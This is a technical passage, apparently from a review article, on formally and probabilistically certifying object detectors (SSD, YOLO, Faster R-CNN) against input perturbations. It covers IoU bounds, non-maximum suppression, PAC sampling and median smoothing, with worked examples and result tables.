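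IoUCert, the method of Brückner and colleagues, finds this second value by a change of variables. It searches over the edges, for which IoU has a simple formula, but keeps the original limits on the centre c and width w. For a left edge z₀ and a right edge z₂, the limits are

2c_min ≤ z₀ + z₂ ≤ 2c_max,  w_min ≤ z₂ − z₀ ≤ w_max.

In the example, the sum of the edges must be between 80 and 120 and their difference between 82 and 122. On a graph of z₂ against z₀, these limits enclose a tilted rectangle. Bounding each edge independently gives the larger upright rectangle around it, whose corners contain values the network can't output. The change of variables loses no information, because each box corresponds to exactly one set of offsets.

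The search over the tilted rectangle is also finite. IoU has no maximum or minimum in the interior except where an edge of the box lines up with an edge of the object, because the slope changes abruptly there. Along the border, between such points, it either changes steadily or stays constant. For the left and right edges, that leaves 13 points to check:

- the four corners of the rectangle;
- eight points where one edge of the box lines up with the object and the centre or width is at a limit;
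- the point where both edges line up with the object.

The top and bottom edges give another 13, and combining the two sets makes 13 × 13 = 169 candidate boxes. IoUCert discards any that violate the limits or have a negative width or height, then calculates the IoU of the rest. The smallest and largest IoU values are the exact bounds for the given offset intervals. The number of candidates is the same for every detector, however large.

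The offset intervals may still be loose. YOLOv3 uses LeakyReLU units, which return positive inputs unchanged and multiply negative ones by a small factor, such as 0.1. When an input could be positive or negative, the verifier needs one straight line that stays below the function across the input's whole range. An earlier method always gave this line a slope of 0.1. Brückner and colleagues instead use a slope of 1 when the range extends further above zero than below it, and 0.1 when it extends further below. For an input between −2 and 5, their choice reduces the area between the upper and lower lines from 15.75 to 6.3.

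### Selecting the box and reaching a verdict

An anchor-based detector produces many boxes, and the perturbation may change which one scores highest. IoUCert therefore keeps every box that could score highest. It finds the highest lower bound on any box's score and drops the boxes whose upper bound is below it. If three boxes have score intervals of [0.5, 0.9], [0.7, 0.8] and [0.2, 0.6], IoUCert keeps the first two and drops the third, because the third scores at most 0.6 and the second always scores at least 0.7.

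The algorithm then gives one of three verdicts:

- **Robust:** every remaining box is certain to meet the IoU threshold and has the correct class, and the score is certain to meet its threshold.
- **Non-robust:** no remaining box can meet the IoU threshold, or the score is certain to be too low, or every remaining box has the wrong class.
- **Unknown:** the bounds don't settle the matter, or the remaining boxes disagree about the class.

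If the verdict is unknown, the verifier uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller cases and computes new bounds for each. It can divide the range of perturbations, or treat a unit's positive and negative inputs as separate cases. The verifier answers the original question once it shows that every case is robust or that one is non-robust. The method is exact in principle, but in practice it may run out of time.

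The certificate covers only the highest-scoring box. Brückner and colleagues argue that this loses no generality for an image with one object, because NMS and similar steps always keep the top box. But their definition of a correct output requires exactly one box, and a detector that normally returns several could keep a good box at the top and add a false one below it. The certificate therefore applies in full only if the user discards every box except the top one.

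### Results for SSD and YOLO

Brückner and colleagues tested IoUCert on 50 images per model that the model handled correctly before any change. The SSD and YOLOv3 models detect runways in LARD images and have about 11.3 million and 8.7 million parameters, respectively. The YOLOv2 model detects everyday objects and has a much smaller backbone than the original. The table shows how many of the 50 images IoUCert proved robust to brightness changes of up to ε.

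| Model | Image size | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 128 × 128 | 40 | 9 | 0 |
| YOLOv2, small backbone | 52 × 52 | 47 | 28 | 4 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 64 × 64 | 50 | 50 | 47 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 128 × 128 | 50 | 42 | 40 |

Only three of these tests timed out, all for SSD at 0.5. For every other image without a certificate, IoUCert proved that some permitted brightness change makes the detection fail. In one runway image, a perturbation reduced the IoU of the YOLOv3 box from 0.89 to 0.11. SSD withstood contrast changes somewhat better than brightness changes, with 42 images certified at 0.1 and 30 at 0.3. YOLOv3 was very robust to motion blur.

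These counts leave out images on which the model was already wrong, so they are not certified AP. The samples are also small, so a result of 40 successes out of 50 has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points either way. The larger YOLOv3 model was more accurate than the smaller one, with an AP@50 of 98.8% against 86.6%, but less robust to large brightness changes. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the researchers cropped the images for the smaller model to keep the runway at least 10 pixels in size.

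They also put the IoU bounds of Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues into the same verifier. On SSD, the new IoU intervals were 51% to 65% narrower, but the total running time hardly changed. At a brightness change of 0.1, verification averaged 731 seconds per image with the new bounds and 739 with the old. At 0.05, the new bounds were slightly slower, taking 405 seconds rather than 390.

Brückner and colleagues explain that the tighter bounds take longer to compute, which offsets the time saved by examining fewer cases. The reduction in cases was also small. At 0.1, the average number fell from 2,103 to 2,027, less than 4%, so the tighter IoU bounds would have made little difference even if they had taken no extra time to compute. Splitting helps the looser method too. In the anchor example, bounding the edges independently gives a worst-case IoU of 0.38, which fails the threshold, while the exact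 bound of 0.65 passes. If splitting halves both offset ranges around the same centre, the two values become 0.65 and 0.81, and both pass.

### What made these proofs feasible

In one important simplification, Brückner and colleagues replaced max pooling with average pooling in both YOLOv3 and SSD. Pooling layers reduce the resolution of the features, and max pooling does this by keeping the largest value in each small area. A verifier can represent an average exactly because it is a linear operation, whereas a maximum depends on which input is largest.

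They trained a 64 × 64 YOLOv3 model with each kind of pooling to measure the effect. The AP@50 was almost the same, at 86.6% with average pooling and 86.9% with max pooling, but verification was far harder with max pooling. At a brightness change of 0.1, the verifier certified 41 images with max pooling instead of 50 with average pooling, and the average time rose from 20 to 970 seconds. At 0.3, it certified only 15 images with max pooling, and 33 tests timed out. Switching to average pooling seems to lose little accuracy on this small task, but the certificates don't apply to detectors already in use with max pooling. RoI pooling in Faster R-CNN also takes maxima, over a region that can itself move.

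The kind of perturbation affected the size of the problem even more. A single number controls a brightness change, so the permitted images lie along a line. If every value in a 128 × 128 colour image can change separately, there are 49,152 numbers. Brückner and colleagues note that dividing the input range works well only when the input has few dimensions. Their certificates are therefore useful evidence about changes in lighting or camera motion, but don't cover an attacker who makes even tiny changes to individual pixels.

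The images were also small, and each contained one object. Brückner and colleagues leave multiple objects, and the effect of NMS on them, to future work. They expect newer YOLO versions to be difficult to verify because current verifiers don't handle attention layers or output heads without anchors well.

Other groups have proposed detector verifiers since 2025. Brückner and colleagues, who developed a competing method, describe two of these as limited to toy models. They say a third, which gives probabilistic guarantees for a full YOLO pipeline, scales to larger networks but sometimes certifies cases that aren't robust. That would be a more serious fault than failing to scale.

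### The YOLO benchmark at VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which teams run their verifiers on a common set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's YOLO benchmark as using 52 × 52 images and a YOLOv2 model with a much smaller backbone. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the same network, which divides the image into a 13 × 13 grid and predicts five boxes per cell, or 845 in total.

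A verifier succeeds on this benchmark if it proves that at least one of the 845 raw output boxes, before NMS, still predicts the same object with a confidence above a set threshold. IoUCert, by contrast, must show that every box that could score highest is a good one. A model could pass the VNN-COMP test even if a perturbation gave a false box the highest score. Passing therefore rules out one kind of vanishing attack but does not certify the detector's final list.

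The competition also gives evidence of how reliable the verifiers are. In the 2026 main track, Ladner and colleagues counted one result from the winner, α,β-CROWN, that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Venus, the verifier on which IoUCert is built, did not take part. Rounding is another source of error, since many proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers run networks with limited precision.

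None of the detectors verified in this work has two stages. Another VNN-COMP benchmark, on learned indexes (networks that help a database find records), illustrates why such designs are awkward to verify. In the original design, a first network chooses which of several second networks to run. Verifiers handled that choice poorly or not at all, so the benchmark uses one larger network instead. Faster R-CNN makes a similar choice hundreds of times per image when it selects the regions to pass to its second stage.

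## Bounding which boxes survive: proposals and non-maximum suppression

Bounds on a box's position matter only if the box reaches the final list. A detector decides this by comparing scores with a threshold, scores with each other, and overlaps with a limit. The runway verifiers avoided most of these comparisons. *VerifIoU* (2024) leaves NMS and YOLO models to future work, and IoUCert considers one object and keeps only the top-scoring box.

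### Why selection is harder to bound than arithmetic

A comparison can turn a small uncertainty into a completely different outcome, whereas arithmetic usually passes uncertainty on in proportion. In *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?*, Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2023) write the NMS rule as multiplying a lower-ranked box's score by 1 if its IoU with a kept box is below the limit, and by 0 otherwise. Suppose a box scores 0.8, the limit is 0.5 and the verifier has bounded the IoU between 0.49 and 0.51. After NMS the score is either 0.8 or 0. Narrowing the bounds to 0.499 and 0.501 doesn't help, because they still lie on both sides of the limit.

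Whether one box survives also affects which others do. Take three boxes labelled "car", each 100 pixels square, in a row with their centres 25 pixels apart. Box A fits one car exactly, box C fits a second car partly hidden behind it, and box B straddles the two. Neighbouring boxes have an IoU of 0.60, while A and C have an IoU of 0.33. The scores are 0.60 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.52 for C, and both the score threshold and the NMS limit are 0.5.

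On the unaltered image, NMS keeps A, deletes B and keeps C, so the detector finds both cars. If a perturbation lowers A's score to 0.49, A fails the threshold. NMS then keeps B and deletes C, although C's own score, position and label never changed. C is also lost if A stays above the threshold but scores under 0.55, because B then ranks first and NMS deletes both A and C.

In a longer row of overlapping boxes, removing one box can change the whole list that NMS keeps. Suppose five boxes, A to E, are in order of falling score, and each overlaps only its neighbours enough for one to suppress the other. NMS keeps A, C and E, but if A is removed, it keeps B and D instead.

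If the bounds leave the survival of 20 candidate boxes undecided, there are up to 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible sets of survivors. All of these sets are possible only if the boxes are too far apart to suppress each other. In a row of 20 where each box suppresses only its immediate neighbours, 17,711 sets are possible, and if all 20 overlap heavily there are only 21, because at most one box survives. But each additional undecided box that is far from the rest doubles the count, so a verifier can't check every set in a crowded scene.

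### Selection in the middle of a two-stage detector

Faster R-CNN runs NMS twice, once before the second stage begins. Brückner and colleagues name no verifier for a two-stage detector in their review of related work. The difficulties described here are derived from the architecture, not from an attempt to verify such a detector.

A verifier would start with bounds on the objectness scores and offsets of about 20,000 anchors. It would then have to work out which candidates survive the first round of NMS and rank among the top 300. Suppose 280 are certain to be in the top 300 and another 40 could fill the last 20 places. There are about 138 billion ways to fill those places. The second stage processes each proposal separately, so the verifier can bound each of the 320 candidates once instead of repeating the work for every set. It must still account for the fact that any of the 40 uncertain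 candidates may be absent, because an absent box can start a chain like the one above in the final round of NMS.

Each proposal's edges are also uncertain, and they determine which features RoI pooling crops. Common implementations round the edges to positions on the feature grid, which are 16 pixels apart. If the left edge lies between pixels 150 and 170, it rounds to column 9, 10 or 11. Three possible positions for each of the four edges give 81 possible crops. If every edge can move by 51 pixels either way, each has about seven possible positions, which give about 2,401 crops.

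Different crops can give very different features. For example, suppose a pooling cell covers two neighbouring positions in a row of four feature values, 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3, and returns the larger value. The cell returns 0.9 if the crop starts at the first or second position, and 0.3 if it starts at the third. The verifier therefore has to allow for anything from 0.3 to 0.9, even if the perturbation hasn't changed any features. If each feature is also uncertain by 0.05, the interval grows to [0.25, 0.95].

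The verifier could merge all the crops into one set of wide intervals, which is quick but gives loose bounds. Bounding each crop separately would give tighter bounds, but 320 candidates with 81 crops each would require 25,920 runs through the second stage. The second stage also adjusts the proposal, which adds more uncertainty. If a proposal's centre is uncertain by 10 pixels, its width is at most 110 pixels, and the second stage's offset is uncertain by 0.05 of the width, the final centre is uncertain by up to 15.5 pixels.

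### Sampling the outputs of a full-size YOLO model

One-stage detectors have no crops of this kind, so the step left to analyse is NMS, at the end of the pipeline. In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) analyse this step for full-size YOLO models. They estimate that even basic bound propagation could need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for a 640 × 640 colour image, so they treat the network as a black box. They run it on randomly perturbed images and analyse NMS over the range of outputs they observe.

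Their main property concerns one object at a time. The detector passes if its final list contains at least one box with the right class and an IoU of at least τ with the object. They call a failure object disappearance.

The first step estimates how far each raw output can move. The researchers draw 30,000 random perturbations within an ℓ∞ budget and record the largest change in each output. They then draw 5,000 more and scale all the recorded changes by a single factor, just large enough to cover the new ones. Suppose two outputs moved by at most 0.10 and 0.02 in the first batch, and by at most 0.11 and 0.019 in the second. The ratios are 1.10 and 0.95, so the factor is the larger one, 1.10, and the ranges are ±0.11 and ±0.022.

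This design keeps the number of samples manageable because the second batch determines a single number, however many outputs the detector has. To cover a share 1 − α of perturbations with confidence 1 − β, the second batch needs at least

N = 2·ln(1/β)/α + 2 + 2·ln(2/α)/α

samples. With α and β both set to 0.0099, that is about 2,007, so 5,000 is ample. An older sampling method, RCPN, would need more than 11 million samples to bound the IoU of all 25,200 boxes with a similar guarantee.

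### Proving that a good box survives

The second step is to check whether a good box survives NMS for every combination of outputs within the estimated ranges. Liu and colleagues look for a single box that meets two conditions, which avoids listing the possible sets of surviving boxes. They call the boxes that meet both conditions the safe set.

1. The box always has the right class, always passes the score threshold and always has an IoU of at least τ with the object.
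2. No box with a poor fit to the object can ever suppress it. A poor fit means an IoU below τ, and a box can suppress another only if it has the same class, at least as high a score and enough overlap.

If one such box exists, a good box will survive, though which one may vary. NMS either keeps the safe box or deletes it in favour of a higher-ranked box that survives. By the second condition, that box must also fit the object. The proof requires nothing else about the other candidates.

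In the row of cars, suppose A's score can vary between 0.49 and 0.60, nothing else changes and τ is 0.5. B is in the safe set for the first car because its IoU with that car is 0.60 and the only box that can suppress it, A, fits the car perfectly. C is in the safe set for the second car because only B can suppress it, and B also has an IoU of 0.60 with that car. The method therefore certifies both cars. But when A's score falls, the final list contains only B. Under the usual benchmark rule, B counts towards one car and the other is scored as missed. Separate certificates for overlapping objects don't guarantee a separate box for each. With τ at 0.7, B fits neither car well enough, so both certificates fail.

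To check the conditions, Liu and colleagues write them as a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program. Its continuous variables are the raw outputs, limited to their estimated ranges. Its binary variables record which argument attains each maximum or minimum. The quadratic terms come from multiplying widths by heights. A standard solver, Gurobi, then searches for the worst case.

A ratio such as IoU is awkward for the solver, so the researchers use a binary search. For a trial value t, they minimise the intersection minus t times the union. If the minimum isn't negative, the IoU can't be below t, and they try a higher value. They repeat this until the answer is accurate to 0.00001, which takes 17 rounds. For each candidate box, they compute its lowest IoU with the object and the lowest IoU of any box that might suppress it. The guaranteed value is the smaller of the two. For example,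 if a box's IoU never falls below 0.8 but a box with an IoU of 0.6 might suppress it, the guaranteed value is 0.6. Simple tests remove most candidates first, so the whole NMS check takes an average of 4.9 seconds per object.

### Refining the ranges

The estimated ranges include combinations of outputs that the network may never produce. When the solver finds a combination in which the object disappears, the third step estimates its distance from the nearest output the network can produce. If the distance exceeds a small tolerance, the method removes a ball of that radius around the false counterexample and runs the solver again.

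The nearest sampled output is a poor guide to this distance. In a space with so many dimensions, even a combination that the network can produce may lie far from every sample. Liu and colleagues therefore use a smaller radius,

d = max{(B − C(A − B))/(1 + 2C), 0},

where B and A are the distances to the nearest and farthest samples, and C is a constant that they estimate from how the real outputs are spaced. If B = 10, A = 12 and C = 2, the radius is 1.2 instead of 10. With C = 5 it is zero, and the method removes nothing.

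The method refines only once, because the first round brings the largest gain and each round weakens the guarantee. That first round raised the guaranteed IoU by 0.08 to 0.17 on average. If the check still fails, the method returns "unsafe", so that verdict doesn't always mean that a harmful perturbation exists.

### Results on YOLO

Liu and colleagues tested eight YOLO models on 527 objects from 100 COCO images. The perturbations changed each pixel value by at most one or two brightness levels, because larger changes made the detectors too fragile to compare usefully. To check the certificates, they drew a million further random perturbations per object and classed each object as robust or non-robust. The table gives their results for one large model from each of the four YOLO generations, with τ = 0.5.

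| Model | Budget (levels) | Robust objects, of 527 | Share of robust objects certified | Share of non-robust objects certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 1 | 374 | 95.7% | 1.3% |
| YOLOv3 | 2 | 365 | 85.8% | 0.0% |
| YOLOv5x | 1 | 387 | 94.8% | 0.7% |
| YOLOv5x | 2 | 372 | 90.6% | 0.6% |
| YOLOv8x | 1 | 385 | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| YOLOv8x | 2 | 370 | 89.7% | 0.6% |
| YOLO11x | 1 | 390 | 94.9% | 2.9% |
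| YOLO11x | 2 | 379 | 85.2% | 1.4% |

For YOLO11x with the smaller budget, the last column corresponds to four wrongly certified objects out of 137. These may not breach the guarantee, which allows a small share of perturbations to cause failure. The non-robust group is surprisingly large for such faint noise, and probably includes objects that the detectors also miss in the unaltered image.

The method has also been adapted to false boxes. Here the proof can ignore NMS, because NMS only deletes boxes. The proof only has to show that every box that could pass the score threshold fits some real object. Every certificate held up in a test on ten images with three kinds of noise, but such a small test gives little evidence of how often the method would succeed in general.

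### What a PAC guarantee covers

The result is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. Using 37,000 samples per object, Liu and colleagues can state with at least 98% confidence that at most 2% of the perturbations drawn from the chosen distribution make the object disappear. The 98% accounts for the chance that the verification samples are unrepresentative, while the 2% is the failure rate the certificate allows even when they are representative. If the noise in each frame were an independent draw, a camera that records 30 frames a second could lose the object in 36 frames a minute and stay within that limit.

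If 1% of perturbations pushed the outputs beyond the estimated ranges, 5,000 random samples would almost certainly include some of them. They would almost certainly include none if only one in a billion did, but an attacker who follows the gradient instead of sampling at random might still find one quickly.

A simple linear model shows how much less random noise can change a score than the worst-case perturbation. A 640 × 640 colour image has 1,228,800 values. Suppose a score depends equally strongly on each of them, with some raising it and others lowering it. The worst perturbation changes every value by the maximum allowed amount, ε, in the most harmful direction. Under uniform random noise with the same limit, most of the changes cancel out, and the standard deviation of the score is 1,920 times smaller than the worst-case change (√(3 × 1,228,800) = 1,920). No realistic number of random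 samples would come near the worst case. Real detectors aren't linear, but the same cancellation makes random noise a weak test of them.

Liu and colleagues say they aim at realistic disturbances such as sensor noise, and argue that requiring robustness to every perturbation often makes a network perform much worse. They used PGD attacks to judge how tight their IoU bounds were. At τ = 0.5, the guaranteed IoU differed from the IoU under attack by 0.42 to 0.53 on average, a wide gap on a scale from 0 to 1. Because these differences are absolute, the averages don't show how often an attack pushed the IoU below its guaranteed value.

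### Whether the certificates are sound

Brückner and colleagues write that this verifier "suffers from unsound robustness certificates, even for small models". Liu and colleagues, by contrast, describe their method as the first to verify original detectors effectively at a practical scale, and they call its certificate rigorous in the probabilistic sense.

Part of the disagreement may be about words. In formal verification, a sound method never certifies a case in which a harmful perturbation exists. A PAC certificate can't meet that standard, and Liu and colleagues say that PAC methods don't give deterministic guarantees. So a PAC guarantee for a large YOLO model doesn't contradict Lébé and colleagues, who judged in July 2026 that formal verification was not yet applicable to large detection models.

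The phrase "even for small models" suggests a more specific fault, but Brückner and colleagues give no reason or test for the charge. Liu and colleagues' printed pseudocode for the NMS step does appear to be narrower than their definition of the safe set. The definition treats any poorly fitting box of the right class as a possible suppressor, but the pseudocode tests only boxes whose class is uncertain, so it skips those that are certain to have the right class. The check could then miss a badly placed box that is always labelled "car" and deletes the safe box. This error may be in the printed version but not in the software. The low rates of false certificates in the table are somewhat reassuring, but only for random noise.

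### Replacing or removing NMS

A developer could instead choose a selection rule that is easier to bound. Soft-NMS, a popular variant, multiplies the score of an overlapping box by exp(−IoU²/σ) instead of deleting the box. In the earlier example, with a score of 0.8, an IoU between 0.49 and 0.51 and σ = 0.5, the new score lies between 0.48 and 0.49, with no jump. Gilg and colleagues replace NMS with a smooth correction, fitted to data, that adjusts each score according to the box's greatest overlap with any higher-scoring box. Both rules still depend on which box ranks higher, so if two overlapping boxes can swap places, a verifier can't determine which score will be lowered.

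*Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (2020) proposes "non-max-inclusion", which returns one box containing the top-scoring box and those that overlap it. The reasoning is that the correct candidate is unknown during operation, so covering them all is safer. Two boxes that span pixels 0 to 100 and 20 to 120 give a box from 0 to 120, whichever scores higher. But grouping is also a discrete choice. In the row of cars, the rule returns two boxes when A ranks first and one wide box when B does.

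Some detectors need no such rule because their training assigns one prediction to each object. If only a score threshold remains, a box's survival no longer depends on the other boxes' scores, so the verifier can check each box separately, even though twenty undecided boxes can still produce 2²⁰ lists. However, Gilg and colleagues note that one-to-one training reduces duplicates without eliminating them. Without NMS to delete them, a verifier can guarantee a single box per object only by proving that every duplicate stays below the threshold. In 2023 they also judged such detectors slower to train and less accurate than comparable ones with NMS, and YOLO26's optional NMS head suggests that some of the accuracy gap remains.

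In DETR, the predictions also influence one another through attention inside the network. Attention compares its inputs too, but it turns the comparison into weights that change smoothly. If two inputs have attention scores of 2 and 1, each uncertain by 0.05, the first receives a weight between 0.71 and 0.75. If the uncertainty is 0.5, the weight can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.88. The bounds therefore tighten as the perturbation budget shrinks, unlike those for an undecided NMS comparison. But attention multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain features at each layer, so the bounds can still become very loose in a deep network.

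Some later transformer detectors also start their predictions from a fixed number of top-scoring image positions. A verifier for these models would have to account for candidates that may or may not be selected, as it would with the 300 proposals of Faster R-CNN.

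## Smoothing the whole detector as a black box

Chiang and colleagues treated the detector as a black box and smoothed its final lists, after proposals, ranking and NMS, so they did not have to bound any of these selections. The same method therefore works for one-stage and two-stage detectors.

Like smoothing, the sampling method for full YOLO models runs a detector on random inputs, but it leaves the detector unchanged and its guarantee covers only random perturbations. With smoothing, the user deploys a summary of the detector's outputs on thousands of noisy copies of the image instead of the detector itself. The guarantee therefore covers the worst perturbation in the budget, as it does for classifiers.

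### Why an average gives useless bounds

The mean is the obvious way to summarise a box coordinate. Let f be the detector's output for one coordinate, which always lies between l and u, and let g(x) be its average over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For any perturbation δ with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε, Chiang and colleagues derive the bounds

l + (u − l)·Φ((η − ε)/σ) ≤ g(x + δ) ≤ l + (u − l)·Φ((η + ε)/σ),

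where η = σ·Φ⁻¹((g(x) − l)/(u − l)).

The experiments use σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, so ε/σ = 1.44. Suppose an image is 416 pixels wide and the left edge of a box averages 208, the middle of the image. Then η = 0, and the two values of Φ are Φ(−1.44) ≈ 0.075 and Φ(1.44) ≈ 0.925. The bounds on the average are about 31 and 385 pixels, a range that covers most of the image's width.

The bounds are this wide because they use only the average. An average of 208 could come from a detector that puts the edge at 208 on every noisy copy, or from one that puts it at 0 on half the copies and at 416 on the other half. In the second case, a perturbation of norm 0.36 could raise the share of copies at 416 from 50% to 92.5%, which would move the average to 385. The bounds must cover this case even when the detector puts the edge in the same place on every copy.

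The bounds also depend on where the object is. If the edge's average position is 20 pixels instead of 208, the bounds run from about 0 to 171, half as wide. Chiang and colleagues point out that boxes in the middle of the image therefore get the weakest protection.

### Using the median instead

Median smoothing returns the middle value of the noisy predictions. More generally, let h_p(x) be the value below which a share p of the predictions falls, so the median is h_p with p = 0.5. The main lemma of Chiang and colleagues states that for every perturbation with a norm below ε,

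h_a(x) ≤ h_p(x + δ) ≤ h_b(x),

with a = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and b = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

For the median, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, so a is Φ(−1.44) and b is Φ(1.44). The median for the attacked image therefore lies between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the predictions for the original image. If those percentiles are 204 and 212 pixels, no permitted perturbation can move the median edge outside that range.

The proof turns the coordinate into a yes-or-no question so that the argument for smoothed classifiers applies. Let u be the 92.5th percentile of the predicted coordinate over noisy copies of the original image. The question is whether the prediction for a noisy copy is at most u, and the answer is yes for 92.5% of these copies. A perturbation of norm ε can lower that share to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.925) − 1.44), which is 50%. At least half of the predictions for the attacked image are therefore still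 at most u, so their median can't exceed u. The same argument in the other direction gives the lower bound.

The width of the range now depends on how closely the predictions agree, and a few outliers have little effect on it. If the detector puts the edge at 0 instead of 208 on 3% of the copies, the average drops by about 6 pixels, while the lower percentile stays within the main group of predictions. But if it puts the edge at 0 on 10% of the copies, the 7.5th percentile is also 0, and the lower bound is useless.

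In practice the tolerance is smaller, because the percentiles are estimated from a finite sample. Chiang and colleagues use 2,000 noisy copies and choose each bound to hold with 99.999% confidence. By the binomial formula, this means taking roughly the 100th and 1,900th sorted values instead of the 150th and 1,850th. Extreme predictions on more than about 5% of the copies can therefore make a bound useless if they are all too high or all too low.

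Chiang and colleagues also point out that the median always returns a value the detector has produced. If 60% of the copies give one box and 40% another, the median picks the first, while the mean would give a box somewhere in between. But they smooth each coordinate separately, so the median edges can form a box that no copy gave. For example, if a third of the copies place a box from 0 to 60, a third from 20 to 100 and a third from 40 to 80, the smoothed box runs from 20 to 80.

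### Turning a list into a vector

The lemma applies to a single number that the detector outputs for every copy, but a detector returns a list whose length and order can change with the noise. The coordinates of a particular car may be the first entry for one copy and the third for another. Chiang and colleagues therefore convert each list to a vector with fixed positions. Each box has five entries, four for its corner coordinates and one for its class label. They bound the label like any other number, and it is certified only if its upper and lower bounds are the same.

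First they sort the boxes by either objectness score or centre position. Then they pad the shorter vectors with infinities to equal length. A box that appears on only some copies has real coordinates on those copies and infinity on the rest.

One extra detection can upset this scheme. Suppose three cars, each 80 pixels wide, have left edges at 100, 200 and 300, and the detector finds all three perfectly on every noisy copy. On 10% of the copies it also reports a false box with its left edge at 40. Sorting from left to right gives these entries for the left edge:

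| Position in the vector | 90% of copies | 10% of copies | Range for the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 40 to 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 100 to 200 |
| 3 | 300 | 200 | 200 to 300 |
| 4 | ∞ | 300 | 300 to ∞ |

All three cars lose their certificates because each position now mixes two objects. A missed detection has the same effect, since every later box moves up one place.

Chiang and colleagues limit the damage from a false box by binning the boxes by class label, by location in a 3 × 3 grid, or by both, and building a separate vector for each group. With label groups, a false "dog" box doesn't affect the cars. With location groups, even a false "car" box doesn't affect cars in other cells. However, location groups create a new weakness at their borders. A car whose centre falls in one cell on 60% of the copies and in the next cell on 40% has no certificate in either.

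The last component is a denoiser, a network that removes most of the added noise before the detector receives the image. The certificate remains valid because the lemma applies to the denoiser and detector together as one function. Developers normally train detectors on clean photographs, and with a denoiser they don't have to retrain them on noisy ones.

### Certified precision, recall and AP

Chiang and colleagues call a box certifiably correct if its label cannot change and its IoU with the real object stays above a threshold, here 0.5, for every combination of edges within the bounds. They find the lowest IoU by checking 16 corner combinations. Certified recall and certified precision are then

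certified recall = certifiably correct boxes / real objects,

certified precision = certifiably correct boxes / the largest number of boxes that any permitted perturbation could produce.

The denominator of certified precision is the number of positions that could contain a box under attack. A position counts if it contains a box in more than about 7.5% of the noisy copies. If an image has four real objects, two certifiably correct boxes and six positions that could contain a box, its certified recall is 2/4, or 50%, and its certified precision is 2/6, or 33%.

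Computing average precision (AP) normally requires the precision and recall at every score threshold. Changing the threshold changes which boxes enter the vectors, so each threshold needs its own smoothed detector. Chiang and colleagues use five, at objectness thresholds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and take the area under the resulting steps as a lower bound on the true certified AP. Using fixed thresholds also means they don't have to bound the scores themselves, although AP normally depends on the order of the scores.

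### Results on COCO in 2020

They tested three detectors on 5,000 COCO images without retraining any of them. Mask R-CNN is a two-stage detector that also outlines each object.

| Detector | AP@50 before smoothing | AP@50 after smoothing | Certified AP@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66% | 31.93% | 4.21% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

These were the first non-trivial certified AP figures on a large image dataset, and Chiang and colleagues describe them as far below what real applications require. Smoothing reduced YOLOv3's AP by about a third even without an attack. Part of that drop may come from the coarse calculation, since using five steps also underestimates the smoothed detector's ordinary AP.

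The certified figure is low mainly because of false boxes. At the strictest threshold, 0.8, the smoothed YOLOv3 found 20.9% of the real objects, and the method certified 11.4%, more than half of those it found. Precision fell much further, from 91.9% to a certified 29.7%. Multiplying the certified recall and precision at this threshold gives 3.4 percentage points, most of the total certified AP of 4.2%.

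The two-stage detectors were slightly more accurate than YOLOv3 before smoothing, and Chiang and colleagues were surprised that these detectors had a much lower certified AP. This isn't enough evidence to blame region proposals, because the researchers chose the sorting and binning methods on YOLOv3 and then used the same settings for the other two detectors. The models also differ in more than the number of stages, and some may be more sensitive to the noise left after denoising.

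The choice of encoding has a large effect. The next table gives the results for YOLOv3, all with the denoiser.

| Groups | Sorted by | AP@50 | Certified AP@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | score | 17.60% | 1.24% |
| None | location | 21.51% | 1.24% |
| Label | score | 25.27% | 2.67% |
| Label | location | 29.75% | 3.32% |
| Location | score | 27.48% | 3.23% |
| Location | location | 28.90% | 2.67% |
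| Both | score | 30.32% | 3.97% |
| Both | location | 32.04% | 4.18% |

Certified AP was more than three times as high with both kinds of grouping as with none. Every row used the same detector and noise, so the low figures in the first rows come from the conversion to vectors, not from unstable predictions. Removing the denoiser had an even larger effect, reducing the best combination from 32.04% to 9.49% ordinary AP and from 4.18% to 0.44% certified AP.

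With both groupings and location sorting, lowering the score threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 raised ordinary recall from 34.2% to 37.9%, but certified recall fell from 15.0% to 14.7%. The extra low-scoring boxes probably pushed good ones out of position. When Chiang and colleagues sorted by score, which puts such boxes at the end of the vector, certified recall rose from 15.0% to 16.0%.

### How small the budget is

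A norm of 0.36 allows very little change if the attacker spreads it over the image. On a 416 × 416 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square change is about 0.13 of a brightness level per value. The smoothing noise is far larger, with a standard deviation of about 64 levels.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the attack budget grows. Chiang and colleagues tested four budgets on the first 500 images, using YOLOv3 with a score threshold of 0.8. Without an attack, precision was 89.3% and recall was 16.1%.

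| ε | Percentiles that bound the median | Certified precision | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 34.5 and 65.5 | 63.13% | 13.46% |
| 0.25 | 15.9 and 84.1 | 41.39% | 10.79% |
| 0.36 | 7.5 and 92.5 | 28.86% | 9.10% |
| 0.50 | 2.3 and 97.7 | 15.82% | 6.78% |

Precision falls faster because the number of boxes that might appear grows with ε. At ε = 0.10, a false box counts against the detector only if it appears on at least a third of the noisy copies. At ε = 0.50, about one copy in 43 is enough.

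### Loose bounds or a weak attack

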